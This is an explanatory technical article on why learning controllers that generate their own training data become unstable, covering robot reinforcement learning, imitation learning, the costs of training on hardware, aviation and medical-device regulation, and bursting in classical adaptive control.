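# Training instability in controllers that learn from their own data

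## How a learning controller produces its own training data

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a physical system, which control engineers call the plant, and receives a numerical score for the result. A training program then adjusts the controller so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play board games and to control legged robots and racing cars.

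Most machine learning starts from a prepared dataset, but a reinforcement learning controller usually has to generate its data by acting. Training on that data changes how the controller acts, which changes the data it collects next. If an update makes the controller worse, its performance drops immediately, and it then has to recover by learning from data produced by its own poor behaviour.

### One training cycle of a walking robot

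In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, to walk without any simulation beforehand. Twenty times a second, the software reads the *state*, which is the information the controller uses to choose what to do. For the A1, the state consists of the body's tilt, its linear and rotational velocity, the angles and velocities of the joints, which feet touch the ground, and the previous action. A neural network, the *policy*, maps this state to an *action*, which for the A1 is a target angle for each of its 12 joints. A simple position controller then converts these targets into motor torques.

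A twentieth of a second later, the software records the new state and a *reward*. The reward is 1 while the forward speed is between the target speed and twice the target, and it decreases linearly outside that range, with a small penalty for turning. Before the robot acts again, the training program updates the networks, so the next action comes from a slightly different policy. An *episode*, one run of the task, ends when the body rolls or pitches more than 30 degrees. A separate policy, trained earlier, then puts the robot back on its feet.

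For the first minute, the robot took random actions. Early in training it mostly shuffled and edged backwards. After five minutes it inched forward unsteadily, and after ten it took large steps but could not keep its balance. After fifteen it had settled on a more cautious gait that kept it upright. Four runs on a foam-covered floor each needed fewer than 20,000 recorded steps, or about 20 minutes of real time. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had described the first case of a real quadruped learning to walk without pretraining in simulation, which took two hours.

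The recorded data changed as the robot's gait changed. While the robot shuffled, the data covered shuffling, and there were no data on balancing during a long stride until the robot took long strides. Each policy π has its own *distribution of visited states*, d^π(s), which gives the probability of finding the robot in state s when π is in control. Every policy update changes this distribution a little, and a change large enough to matter is usually called distribution shift.

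The cycle amplifies whatever the reward measures. In early trials, Smith and colleagues rewarded forward speed along the robot's own body axis, and the robot began to dive onto its head because a nose-down fall is fast motion along that axis. They fixed this by projecting the velocity onto the ground plane.

Most legged robots now go through this cycle in simulation, with thousands of copies running in parallel, and engineers then transfer the finished policy to the hardware. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) instead simulated one humanoid at a time, to stay close to the conditions of training on a real one. Their method needed about 13 minutes of samples and about 440 falls. Across all their runs that ended in walking, 99% of the falls came before the robot could walk.

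### The policy gradient

The *return* is the total reward over one episode, and the aim of training is a policy with a high expected return. Many algorithms also apply a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, by multiplying each reward by γ for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead (five seconds at 20 steps a second) is multiplied by about 0.37. Discounting biases the objective toward the near future, but it makes learning easier because distant rewards are hard to predict.

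A training program cannot differentiate through a floor or a motor to find out how the return depends on the policy's parameters. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, gets round this. In the form that Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derive, the gradient of expected performance J is

∇J ∝ E [ ∇ log π(a|s) × G ],  with s drawn from d^π and a drawn from π(·|s)

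Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The factor ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. G is the sum of rewards from that moment to the end of the episode, and it scales the move. E is the average over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes there.

Suppose the policy draws the target angle for one joint from a bell curve with mean 0.90 radians and standard deviation 0.05, and it draws 0.95. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (0.95 − 0.90)/0.05² = 20, so a positive G raises the mean. In practice, programmers subtract a baseline from G, typically an estimate of the expected return from that state. The mean then rises if G is above the baseline and falls if it is below. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged and usually makes the gradient estimates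 less noisy.

That estimate comes from a second network, the *critic*, which predicts how much return will follow from a state, or from a state and an action together. In algorithms that train both networks, the policy is called the *actor*.

The formula averages over d^π, the distribution of states that the current policy visits. The policy gradient theorem shows that a program can compute the gradient without calculating how d^π changes with the policy's parameters. The program still needs samples from d^π, and after one update the old samples come from the previous policy.

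### Fresh data and stored data

*On-policy* learning collects data with the current policy, uses it to update the policy, then discards it and collects more. Some on-policy algorithms perform several updates on each batch, and these limit how far the policy may move from the one that collected the batch. This limit is called a trust region.

*Off-policy* learning keeps the data. Each entry in its *replay buffer* holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and the oldest entries drop out when the buffer is full. Old entries stay usable because of what they record. That a certain joint command in a certain posture led to a certain new posture is a fact about the robot, whichever policy issued the command. The critic learns from such an entry by moving its prediction for the state and action toward

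r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ the recorded next state, a′ the action the *current* policy would take there, and Q the critic's own estimate of the return from then on. The actor in turn shifts toward actions that the critic rates highly. REINFORCE has no such substitute for the future. Its G contains the consequences of everything the old policy did later in the episode.

Smith and colleagues chose an off-policy method because reusing past data reduces the time a robot must spend collecting more. They ran 20 critic updates and one actor update in the twentieth of a second between actions.

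Self-generated data is also a problem for off-policy learners that train from a replay buffer. The buffer holds what recent versions of the same learner did, so a bad policy contaminates it too, though more slowly than it contaminates on-policy data. If a robot acts 20 times a second and has a full buffer of 20,000 steps, five minutes of useless behaviour will replace 30% of the buffer, or 6,000 entries that may have been good, with useless ones. The remaining older data limit the damage for a while, but they do not show how the new policy behaves in states that only it visits.

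In supervised learning, a model's performance doesn't affect its training data. An image classifier that gets worse during training is still trained on the same labelled photographs in the next pass. The engineer can also watch the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and compare it with the loss on held-out examples. Policy gradient code has something that looks like a loss, but OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a tutorial with example programs, cautions newcomers against reading it that way. After the first gradient step on a batch, the number has no connection to performance. It can fall without limit while the return collapses, so the tutorial recommends watching only the average return. *Ctrl-Z* (Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues, 2019) warns that once an agent's performance falls, the data it collects may be too poor for a quick recovery.

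### Three meanings of instability

People who train controllers use the word "instability" for three different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

*Noisy returns* are returns that vary between episodes even though the policy does not change. A robot running the same network gets a different return each time because the ground varies and the policy samples its actions at random. Averaging over more episodes reduces this variation.

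*Performance collapse* is a large fall in return during training from which the agent recovers slowly or not at all. The policy itself has become worse, so the fall still appears after the returns are averaged.

*Physical instability* is a property of the machine under a given controller, and it can be defined without reference to learning. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) defines stability by comparing two copies of a system that start in slightly different states and receive slightly different inputs. The system is stable if the gap between the copies stays within a fixed multiple of those differences and the effect of each difference shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. In an unstable system, the effect of a small push can grow until the machine falls over or hits a limit.

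Training can fail even when the robot is physically stable, as when it learns to lie flat on the floor. Training may also proceed smoothly on a biped, which tips over without active control. Shaking may also have a cause outside the learned part of the controller. Smith and colleagues found that, in simulation, too little damping in the A1 robot's hand-designed position controller made the motion unstable, while too much kept the robot from reaching its target speed.

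### Why a learner needs to see its own mistakes

Self-generated data can cause problems, but learners do badly without them. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of identical networks on Atari video games. Both networks learned from the same batches in the same order, but only one, the active agent, played the game and produced the data. The other, the passive agent, generally failed to learn, even though the same data were sufficient for the active agent.

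In a harsher version, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and continued training the copy on the original's play. The copy began with a near-optimal policy but deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. They attribute this to the network overrating actions that rarely appear in the data. An agent in control tries such an action, gets a lower return than it predicted, and corrects its estimate, whereas a passive agent can't test the action. The evidence comes from games and a few small control tasks with discrete actions, so it shows the mechanism but not how large the effect would be on a real machine.

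In imitation learning, a controller learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward. A driving network, for example, might learn from recordings of human drivers. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as a supervised dataset. Good drivers stay near the centre of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back there. A small steering error takes the car to a position missing from the recordings, where the network steers worse, and the errors compound.

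Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. Let an episode last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let the imitator disagree with the expert with probability ε on the states the *expert* visits. Then

cost of imitator ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

The bound contains T² because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can ruin all the remaining steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound on the extra loss is of order 100. The total loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. If the first mistake does ruin every later step, the expected loss is about 37 of the 100 steps, even though the network was right 99% of the time on its training distribution.

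DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, moves the data collection to where the learner goes:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy takes control and visits whatever states its own errors lead to.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The program adds the labelled states to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and returns to step 2.

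At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that did best in validation. If that policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states that it visits itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With the same numbers and u near 1, the extra cost is of order 1, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning.

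This linear growth depends on several conditions. A person or planning program must be able to label the learner's states. The expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes; if it can't, as with a biped past its tipping point, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The network must be able to represent a policy that reaches the low error rate on the whole mixed dataset, which is harder to fit than clean demonstrations. The training procedure must also be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues establish this for strongly convex losses, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Finally, the guarantee requires on the order of uT rounds with unlimited data in each, or u²T² when each round yields only a few trajectories.

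Behaviour cloning can also avoid quadratic growth, which *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows is partly due to the choice of loss function. The number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with T if training uses the logarithmic loss, the expert is deterministic, the network can represent the expert, and all time steps share one set of parameters. Under those conditions, querying the expert interactively brings no improvement without further assumptions.

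The guarantee that an imitator's errors will not compound badly relies on it matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is reasonable for a button press, but not for most physical controllers, whose actions are continuous. A steering angle of 0.301 counts as an error if the expert chose 0.300, so the imitator is wrong at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially in T, the number of steps. This can happen even when the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, provided the imitator is a smooth, deterministic function of the state. The proof constructs demonstrations that fit two different plants, and any such policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of them. If the plant may be unstable on its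 own, no method that learns only from the expert's trajectories can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states avoid these worst cases. Zhang and colleagues achieve this with little effort by adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the data include small deviations and the expert's corrections. They also prove that, for plants that are stable on their own, it is enough for the policy to commit to a short sequence of actions at a time instead of reacting at every step.

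Neither technique requires the learner to collect data. On a simulated humanoid, the added noise was more reliable than DAgger, which did worse when the learned policies performed poorly during data collection. Ross and colleagues had anticipated that early policies would make many mistakes and visit states that a better policy will never see, so their algorithm has an optional setting in which the expert shares control with the learner in the first rounds.

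## What failed training costs, and whether to learn on the real machine

An early policy that reaches bad states does no harm in a simulator, but on a robot it may ruin a motor, and in a machine that people already rely on it may hurt someone. An engineer therefore has to decide, before choosing an algorithm, where the learning will take place and whether it will stop once the controller goes into service.

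### Freeze, retrain or keep learning

The most cautious choice is to train the policy in simulation and freeze its parameters before running it on the real machine. If performance collapses during training, the engineer loses computing time and restarts from an earlier copy. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) lists fusion plasma control, balloon navigation and gravitational wave detectors among the successes of this approach, and most legged robots get their controllers the same way.

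Simulation also allows far more training than hardware would. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in a simulator of the Open Ant, a small four-legged robot, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours. One physical robot would have needed more than three years for that. They then picked ten policies with simulated speeds evenly spaced from 13 to 23 centimetres per second and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes, with no further learning. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. Ten policies on one robot are a small sample, but the policy with the best simulated return may not be the best one for the hardware.

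A frozen policy also can't adjust when the plant wears or its load changes. Control engineers had to choose whether to fix a controller or keep adjusting it long before neural networks. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) explains that robust control looks for one fixed controller that copes with every disturbance within set bounds, while adaptive control keeps adjusting the controller's parameters during operation.

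Periodic retraining is a compromise in which the manufacturer collects data from machines in service, trains a new version elsewhere and releases it only if it passes its tests. If training collapses, the release is delayed, but the old version keeps working. The plant can still drift between releases, and if the tests miss a bad policy, that policy will produce the next round of data. Makers of medical device software in the United States can agree on such a scheme with the regulator in advance.

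A controller that keeps learning in operation can respond to changes nobody planned for. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot*, trained a platform on six soft, 3D-printed struts to balance a puck. Halfway through training, they damaged three struts with bolt cutters. Training continued without a reset, and the resulting policies balanced the puck about as well as those trained on an intact platform.

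A controller that learns on the real machine also applies every bad update to it. Lupu and colleagues cite adaptive controllers that learn during operation on remote-controlled aircraft, quadcopters and ground vehicles. But traditional adaptive control updates a linear controller, which can fail in far fewer ways than a neural network. Reinforcement learning on hardware has mostly been done on research machines, such as the A1 and a small quadcopter.

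Many of these experiments fall between the options. The A1 learned to walk on the real robot, but researchers watched it and could have frozen the policy before anyone relied on it. This kind of training puts the hardware at risk, but not the eventual users.

### What training on hardware has cost

Most published performance collapses happened in simulators and video games, where no hardware can break. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that much of the research has focused on games and simulated control, and Lupu and colleagues still describe simulation as the predominant method in 2026. More data from robots is becoming available, including more than 100 training runs in one 2026 study. For most collapses, however, the published curves show how much return was lost but not how many motors the same collapse would have burned out on a real robot.

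Simulators usually don't record damage either. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, point out that a simulated household robot can count as successful even if its way of doing the task would have broken something. Their software gives each object a health score of 100 and lowers it at every time step by

damage = Λ × max(α F∥ + β F⊥ − E, 0)

F∥ is the contact force in line with the object's acceleration, as in a collision, and F⊥ is the remaining contact force, as in squeezing. α and β weight these forces, E is the load the object can bear without damage, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up above that load. The training program can subtract lost health from the reward or end the episode when something breaks. The score distinguishes rough handling from gentle handling, but it does not predict repair costs because users choose the coefficients.

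Lupu and colleagues describe their robot's damage and repairs in unusual detail. The robot weighs 1.2 kilograms, and its parts cost about $2,200. In 80-minute trials, it learned to walk from scratch in about an hour with two different algorithms. In one trial a leg broke, perhaps because a screw was missing, and they repaired it within ten minutes. The robot also sometimes became tangled in its cables, and someone had to pause the run, free it and put it back. During development, the foot tips wore down, a hip cover fractured, leg housings and the outer shell cracked, and the plastic gears in the cheaper motors wore out. They attribute the mechanical failures mainly to ground impacts, loads on the joints and accumulated stress. They also shortened the opening period of random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because these actions could damage the robot.

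These problems came from exploration and ordinary walking. A policy that learned to walk and then lost the ability would presumably add to them, but the list doesn't show by how much, because every trial with the off-policy algorithm ended in stable walking.

Wear also changes the machine the controller is learning about. Avtges and colleagues compared a freshly printed strut with one used for about 80 hours. The worn strut was 124 millimetres long instead of 136, and it extended about 12% further for each turn of its motor. Old entries in a replay buffer therefore go out of date as the machine wears. The struts in this study survived more than 80 hours without an accidental break, whereas breakages complicated a 20-hour training run on an earlier soft robot arm.

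A run can also fail without anything breaking. The puck sometimes slid into a corner of the platform and stayed there, and the data then varied too little for the learner to learn much. With no reset routine, this could ruin the whole run. Avtges and colleagues addressed the problem by setting the first target positions near the centre and widening the area over the first half of training. Without that schedule, the robot could not learn to balance the puck at arbitrary points consistently, or at all.

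Training on a real robot also takes up the time of the person standing next to it. For *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers trained a compact legged robot, the D'Kitty. Their software checked the robot's height and tilt and, if it was not upright, waited for a person to set it back on its feet. Sometimes the software wrongly registered the reset as finished and began an episode, so the researchers had to filter out false starts. When several robots shared the floor, they could collide. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that human fatigue, slow human reactions and the cost of constant supervision limit how long and at what scale robots can train.

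A laboratory can hand some of this work to another machine, paying for a robot arm and a treadmill instead of an attendant. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), the arm holds a humanoid upright while it learns to walk on the treadmill. The arm descends by two centimetres over 50,000 steps, until it bears almost none of the humanoid's weight. If the humanoid's torso tips too far, or the arm's sensor measures a large sideways or forward force, the arm lifts the humanoid and training starts again.

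The damage and delay caused by a fall vary enormously between machines. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) records 38 falls on surfaces that included concrete and unpaved roads. The only hardware failures were two cases of loose screws and glue, and after most falls the robot was running again within three to five seconds. If a real robot fell about 440 times, as Bohlinger and Peters's simulated humanoid did, and took five seconds to recover each time, it would spend about 37 minutes recovering. If a person needed two minutes to lift and check the robot after each fall, recovery would take almost 15 hours.

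Those documented losses amount to worn parts and working hours. More serious consequences are mostly anticipated rather than documented. *SafeFall* (2025), for example, describes a system for protecting full-scale humanoids, on the premise that a fall could do catastrophic damage. The controllers for fusion plasma, balloons and gravitational wave detectors learned in simulation, so their success doesn't show how much harm a training collapse would do on the real system. A bad policy could foreseeably overheat servers in a data centre or make a medical pump deliver too much insulin, but these are risks rather than recorded losses. The fatal crash of an X-15 research aircraft in 1967 was a real loss with a self-adjusting controller on board, but that controller was not a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

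### When a temporary drop is tolerable

Whether to learn on the real machine depends largely on whether the operator can undo what a bad policy does. *Leave no Trace* (2017) describes an agent that learns to reset itself between attempts and stops an attempt early if it seems to be heading for a state it can't return from. In simulation, this reduced the number of resets that a person had to carry out. It works less well early in learning, when the agent can't yet predict the consequences of its actions. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach. An insulin overdose is more like the broken glass, because nobody can remove the insulin after the injection and a carer can only treat its effects.

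The speed of the plant matters too. A large building warms over minutes or hours, so there is time to notice a bad cooling policy and switch to another controller, whereas a biped can pass its tipping point in a fraction of a second. But a slow plant also produces data slowly. If a change of setting takes an hour to show its full effect, one building yields 24 such results a day, while the A1 recorded 20 steps a second. A cooling controller could take weeks to recover from a collapse by further learning, so the operator of a slow plant should plan to replace a bad policy rather than wait for it to improve.

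That requires a fallback controller. *SafeFall* gives a humanoid a protective policy that takes over to limit the damage when a monitor detects a fall the robot can no longer prevent. Until then, the monitor does not interfere with the normal controller. A fallback can also make matters worse. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a training method that uses a recovery controller when the robot gets into trouble. In simulation, recovery controllers that prevented too few falls led to roughly three times as many falls as PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, and the robot earned almost no reward. An engineer therefore needs to measure how often a fallback succeeds before relying on it. Safety filters, which replace actions they classify as dangerous, need the same test.

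Engineers can sometimes design the task so that it hardly needs resets. Lupu and colleagues had their robot walk back and forth inside a circle of 30 centimetres radius and reversed the rewarded direction when it crossed the edge, so nobody had to carry it back to the start. This does not work for every task. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that algorithms that in principle need no resets have failed at challenging tasks without them.

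A light robot that gets back on its feet in seconds is a reasonable candidate for learning on the real machine. There is a strong case for a frozen policy if the plant is fast, the controller's mistakes can't be undone, and nobody has tested a fallback. That case remains strong even when the plant drifts, and periodic retraining can then deal with the drift.

### What regulators allow

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which defines reinforcement learning but leaves guidance on it to a later issue. The paper mainly covers supervised learning, with some first objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels. It applies to systems that assist people or act under their full oversight, but not to those with more autonomy.

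Even within that scope, EASA limited how safety-critical a learned component could be. Aviation engineers assign each component an assurance level based on how critical it is to safety, with A the most demanding. EASA said it would initially accept no learned components at levels A or B in aircraft systems that use supervised learning, and only level D components in those that use unsupervised learning. It explained that there was still little operational experience with the guidance and that it did not yet have methods for demonstrating compliance with some objectives at the highest levels.

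EASA followed with a formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA would extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. Public comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had still not responded to them in September, and a second proposal was to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

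EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning to the guidance in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which it released on 3 June and opened for comment until 12 August. The draft also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Covering reinforcement learning does not necessarily permit a controller to learn in flight, because a policy can be trained in simulation and then frozen. EASA's announcement does not mention learning in flight. For a September conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) suggested questions that authorities could put to applicants, including how they will detect and manage degraded performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

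In December 2022, the US Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets a manufacturer change a medical device without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already approved or cleared. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (4 December 2024) sets out what such a plan should contain for software that uses AI. The current edition is from August 2025.

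The 2024 text expressly includes models that software updates automatically, which it calls "continuous learning", as well as models that people update by hand. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

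Healthcare Dive reported that the manufacturer should also state whether changes will be automatic or manual, and whether they will be the same on every device or vary by clinic or patient. Whether they vary matters for a controller that adapts to one person's body, because its versions would diverge after release. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

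In a law firm's summary of the August version of the FDA's guidance, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that the manufacturer must carry out the changes exactly as authorised. The guidance is not binding, and it does not lower the standard of safety and effectiveness for devices. It does not cover the drug in a drug-device combination product, or changes too small to need a new application, which manufacturers must document under separate quality rules. For high-risk, life-sustaining or implantable devices, the FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss a plan with its reviewers early.

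An insulin pump that keeps learning is therefore not automatically excluded, but its maker would have to specify beforehand what may change and what tests each change must pass. A manufacturer that retrains a model every few months can do this fairly easily. A policy that changes 20 times a second, as the A1's did, leaves no time for a clinical test between updates. The maker would probably have to let the new policy learn in the background while a tested one controls the pump, and switch to the new one only after it meets the acceptance criteria.

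## When smooth operation gives the controller too little information

At every sample, many of the adaptive controllers that preceded neural policies use an estimator to fit a simple model of the plant to recent measurements, then a design formula to convert the model into a control law. The measurements come from a plant that the controller is driving, so an adaptive controller also generates its own training data. In the 1980s, control theorists studied a puzzling failure they called *bursting*, in which a controller could run well for a long time, suddenly break down, recover, and later break down again.

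This instability results from the good performance that precedes it. A controller that holds the plant steady produces small, repetitive signals, which contain little information about how the plant would respond to other inputs.

### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose y is the deviation of a plant's output from its target, u is the control signal, and the plant follows

y(t+1) = 1.2 y(t) + u(t)

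Without control, a deviation grows by 20% per step. The control law u = −k y changes the equation to y(t+1) = (1.2 − k) y(t). For a deviation to shrink to a fifth of its size at each step, the closed-loop factor 1.2 − k must be 0.2, so k should be 1.

The controller starts without the numbers 1.2 and 1. It assumes the form y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t), estimates a and b from the data, and sets k = (a − 0.2)/b. Once k is 1, u always equals −y, and the model's prediction becomes (a − b) y(t). The data show only that a − b is 0.2. The true pair (1.2, 1) fits perfectly, but so does (0.3, 0.1), and both give k = 1. The difference starts to matter when noise adds a small error to the estimate of a, here 0.15:

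| Estimate (a, b) | Resulting k | Real closed-loop factor |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1) | 1 | 0.2 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 1 | 0.2 |
| (1.35, 1) | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| (0.45, 0.1) | 2.5 | −1.3 |

With a factor of −1.3, the output changes sign and grows by 30% in magnitude at every step. A deviation of 0.01 reaches about 1.9 after 20 steps.

An error e in a changes k by e/b, so the controller becomes more sensitive to this error as the estimate of b approaches zero. With e = 0.15, the loop is unstable once b falls below 0.125. Hovd and Bitmead describe the general case in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*. Noise moves the estimates along the set of models that fit the data. This does no harm until the estimates come close to an uncontrollable model, one with a part that the input cannot steer, and then the controller makes violent moves.

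Those moves supply the missing information. At k = 2.5, the data give a − 2.5b = −1.3. Only a = 1.2 and b = 1 satisfy both this and the earlier condition a − b = 0.2, so the estimates return to the true values, k returns to 1 and the output settles. The signals are then quiet again, and the drift can restart.

The output shows little sign that the parameter estimates are drifting. In one of Hovd and Bitmead's simulations, a controller with five unknown parameters followed a reference signal that could determine only four. The estimates drifted over about two million samples, but the tracking looked much the same as in a second run without drift.

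### Persistent excitation

Excitation is variation in the control signal rich enough to reveal how the plant responds. To make this exact, let w(t) be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, which in the example is (y, u). The signals are *persistently exciting* if there are a window length T and a number δ > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

w(t)w(t)ᵀ + w(t+1)w(t+1)ᵀ + … + w(t+T)w(t+T)ᵀ ≥ δ I

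where I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that within every window the signals vary by at least a minimum amount in every direction of the parameter space. Under the law u = −y, the vector w is always a multiple of (1, −1). The sum is therefore zero in the direction (1, 1), which is the direction from (0.3, 0.1) to (1.2, 1).

A controller can determine two parameters from each sine wave in the input and one from a constant input. A thermostat with a fixed set point, for example, may learn how much heat holds a room at 20 degrees but not how quickly the room responds to a change.

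Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several widely used estimation algorithms could burst. He attributed the bursting to reference signals that did not excite the plant persistently, so disturbances could move the estimates. He proposed adding input signals with a rich spectrum.

### When excitation is not enough

Later work found that a persistently exciting signal may still be too weak. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, analysed a very simple regulator with one adjustable gain, a constant target output r, and a constant disturbance d such as a misaligned actuator might cause. If φ is the error in the estimated plant coefficient, the output follows

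y(t+1) = −φ y(t) + r + d

The output stays exactly at r when φ = d/r, because the error in the coefficient then cancels the disturbance. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives an example with a true coefficient of 1.5, a target of 1 and a disturbance of 0.9. The estimate settles at 2.4, and the output equals the target. But the closed-loop factor is −d/r, so if the disturbance is larger than the target, the estimate moves toward a value that makes the loop unstable. This happens even though a constant non-zero target is persistently exciting for a single parameter.

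España and Praly traced the resulting cycle. While φ is below 1, the output stays near (r + d)/(1 + φ) and φ slowly rises. Once φ passes 1, the output grows rapidly until the disturbance is negligible by comparison. The estimator can then correct φ quickly, and the output drops sharply. These bursts are short, but the slow rise in φ between them can take very long. If r and d have the same sign, their simulations suggest that the bursts eventually give way to a steady oscillation. If the signs are opposite, the bursts can continue indefinitely, and some solutions grow without limit. A regulator normally works with r and d both near zero, where a tiny change in either can switch it from one behaviour to another.

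A better algorithm may not solve the problem. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that a wide class of estimators can burst under arbitrarily small disturbances. His construction starts with signals so weak that a disturbance of size δ can hide the difference between the true model and a wrong one. The disturbance makes the measurements match the wrong model exactly, so an estimator that learns correctly from clean data converges to the wrong model. When the signals grow, the error jumps to roughly the size of the signals times the distance between the wrong parameters and the true ones. A smaller disturbance requires weaker signals beforehand but does not make the burst smaller.

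The frequency of the excitation also matters. Early stability proofs assumed that the model had the right structure, and in 1982 Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein showed that a controller could become unstable when it did not. Their controller assumed a plant with the transfer function 2/(s + 1), which describes how the plant amplifies and delays each frequency. The real plant had an additional factor, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), for fast, well-damped behaviour that an engineer might reasonably leave out. The simple model is stable at any feedback gain, but the real plant becomes unstable at a gain of about 17. At 16.1 radians per second the real plant's output lags by half a cycle, so the response has the opposite sign to the model's prediction. A reference signal or disturbance at that frequency could drive the gains up until the loop became unstable.

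The counterexample prompted a debate about what adaptive controllers need from their signals. In *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984), Åström found that persistent excitation played a major role in such failures. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, then derived a precise boundary for slow adaptation on a plant that is already stable. With one parameter and periodic signals, the estimate is stable if

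Σ |wₖ|² Re H(jωₖ) > 0

and unstable if the sum is negative. Here wₖ is the strength of the signal at frequency ωₖ, and H describes how an error in the parameter shows up in the measured error. The real part of H is negative where the response lags by more than a quarter of a cycle, and at those frequencies the average update moves the parameter the wrong way. If H(s) = 1/(s + 1)², for instance, the real part is 0.48 at 0.5 radians per second and −0.12 at 2. A signal that contains both frequencies makes the estimate drift away from the true value if it has more than four times as much energy at the higher one. Slower adaptation only slows the drift.

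Bursts can also occur without a slow drift. Sensor noise passes through the estimator into the controller's gains, so the loop acts like a system whose coefficients vary at random. In Åström's simplest model, deviations usually decay, but occasionally a run of unfavourable coefficient values makes them grow. The distribution of deviations has fat tails, and its variance is infinite if the coefficient noise is strong enough. A long record of small deviations therefore doesn't reliably indicate how large the next excursion will be.

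### Remedies and their prices

Adding a probing signal to the input can supply the missing information. In the worked example, an engineer could add 0.1 or −0.1 at random to u at each step. The estimator could then separate a from b, but the output would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.1 for as long as the probing continued. Engineers also can't always choose the signals that enter a working plant. If they know roughly which frequencies the plant and the model differ at, they can filter those frequencies out of the update, as Kokotovic and colleagues suggest.

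A *dead zone* stops the updates while the error is below a threshold, so that noise alone can't move the estimates. To set the threshold, the engineer has to know how large the disturbance may be. In España and Praly's regulator with r = 0 and slow adaptation, a threshold below about half the disturbance cannot keep the gain in the stable range, and one at least as large as the disturbance guarantees that it stays there. The dead zone makes the controller less accurate, because it stops correcting errors that it could have removed.

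Tsakalis measured this drawback in a simulation that alternated between 85 time units of weak reference signal with a disturbance and 15 time units with a reference of 1 and no disturbance. The dead zone greatly reduced the bursts, but the tracking error peaked near 2, twice the reference, during the strong-signal periods.

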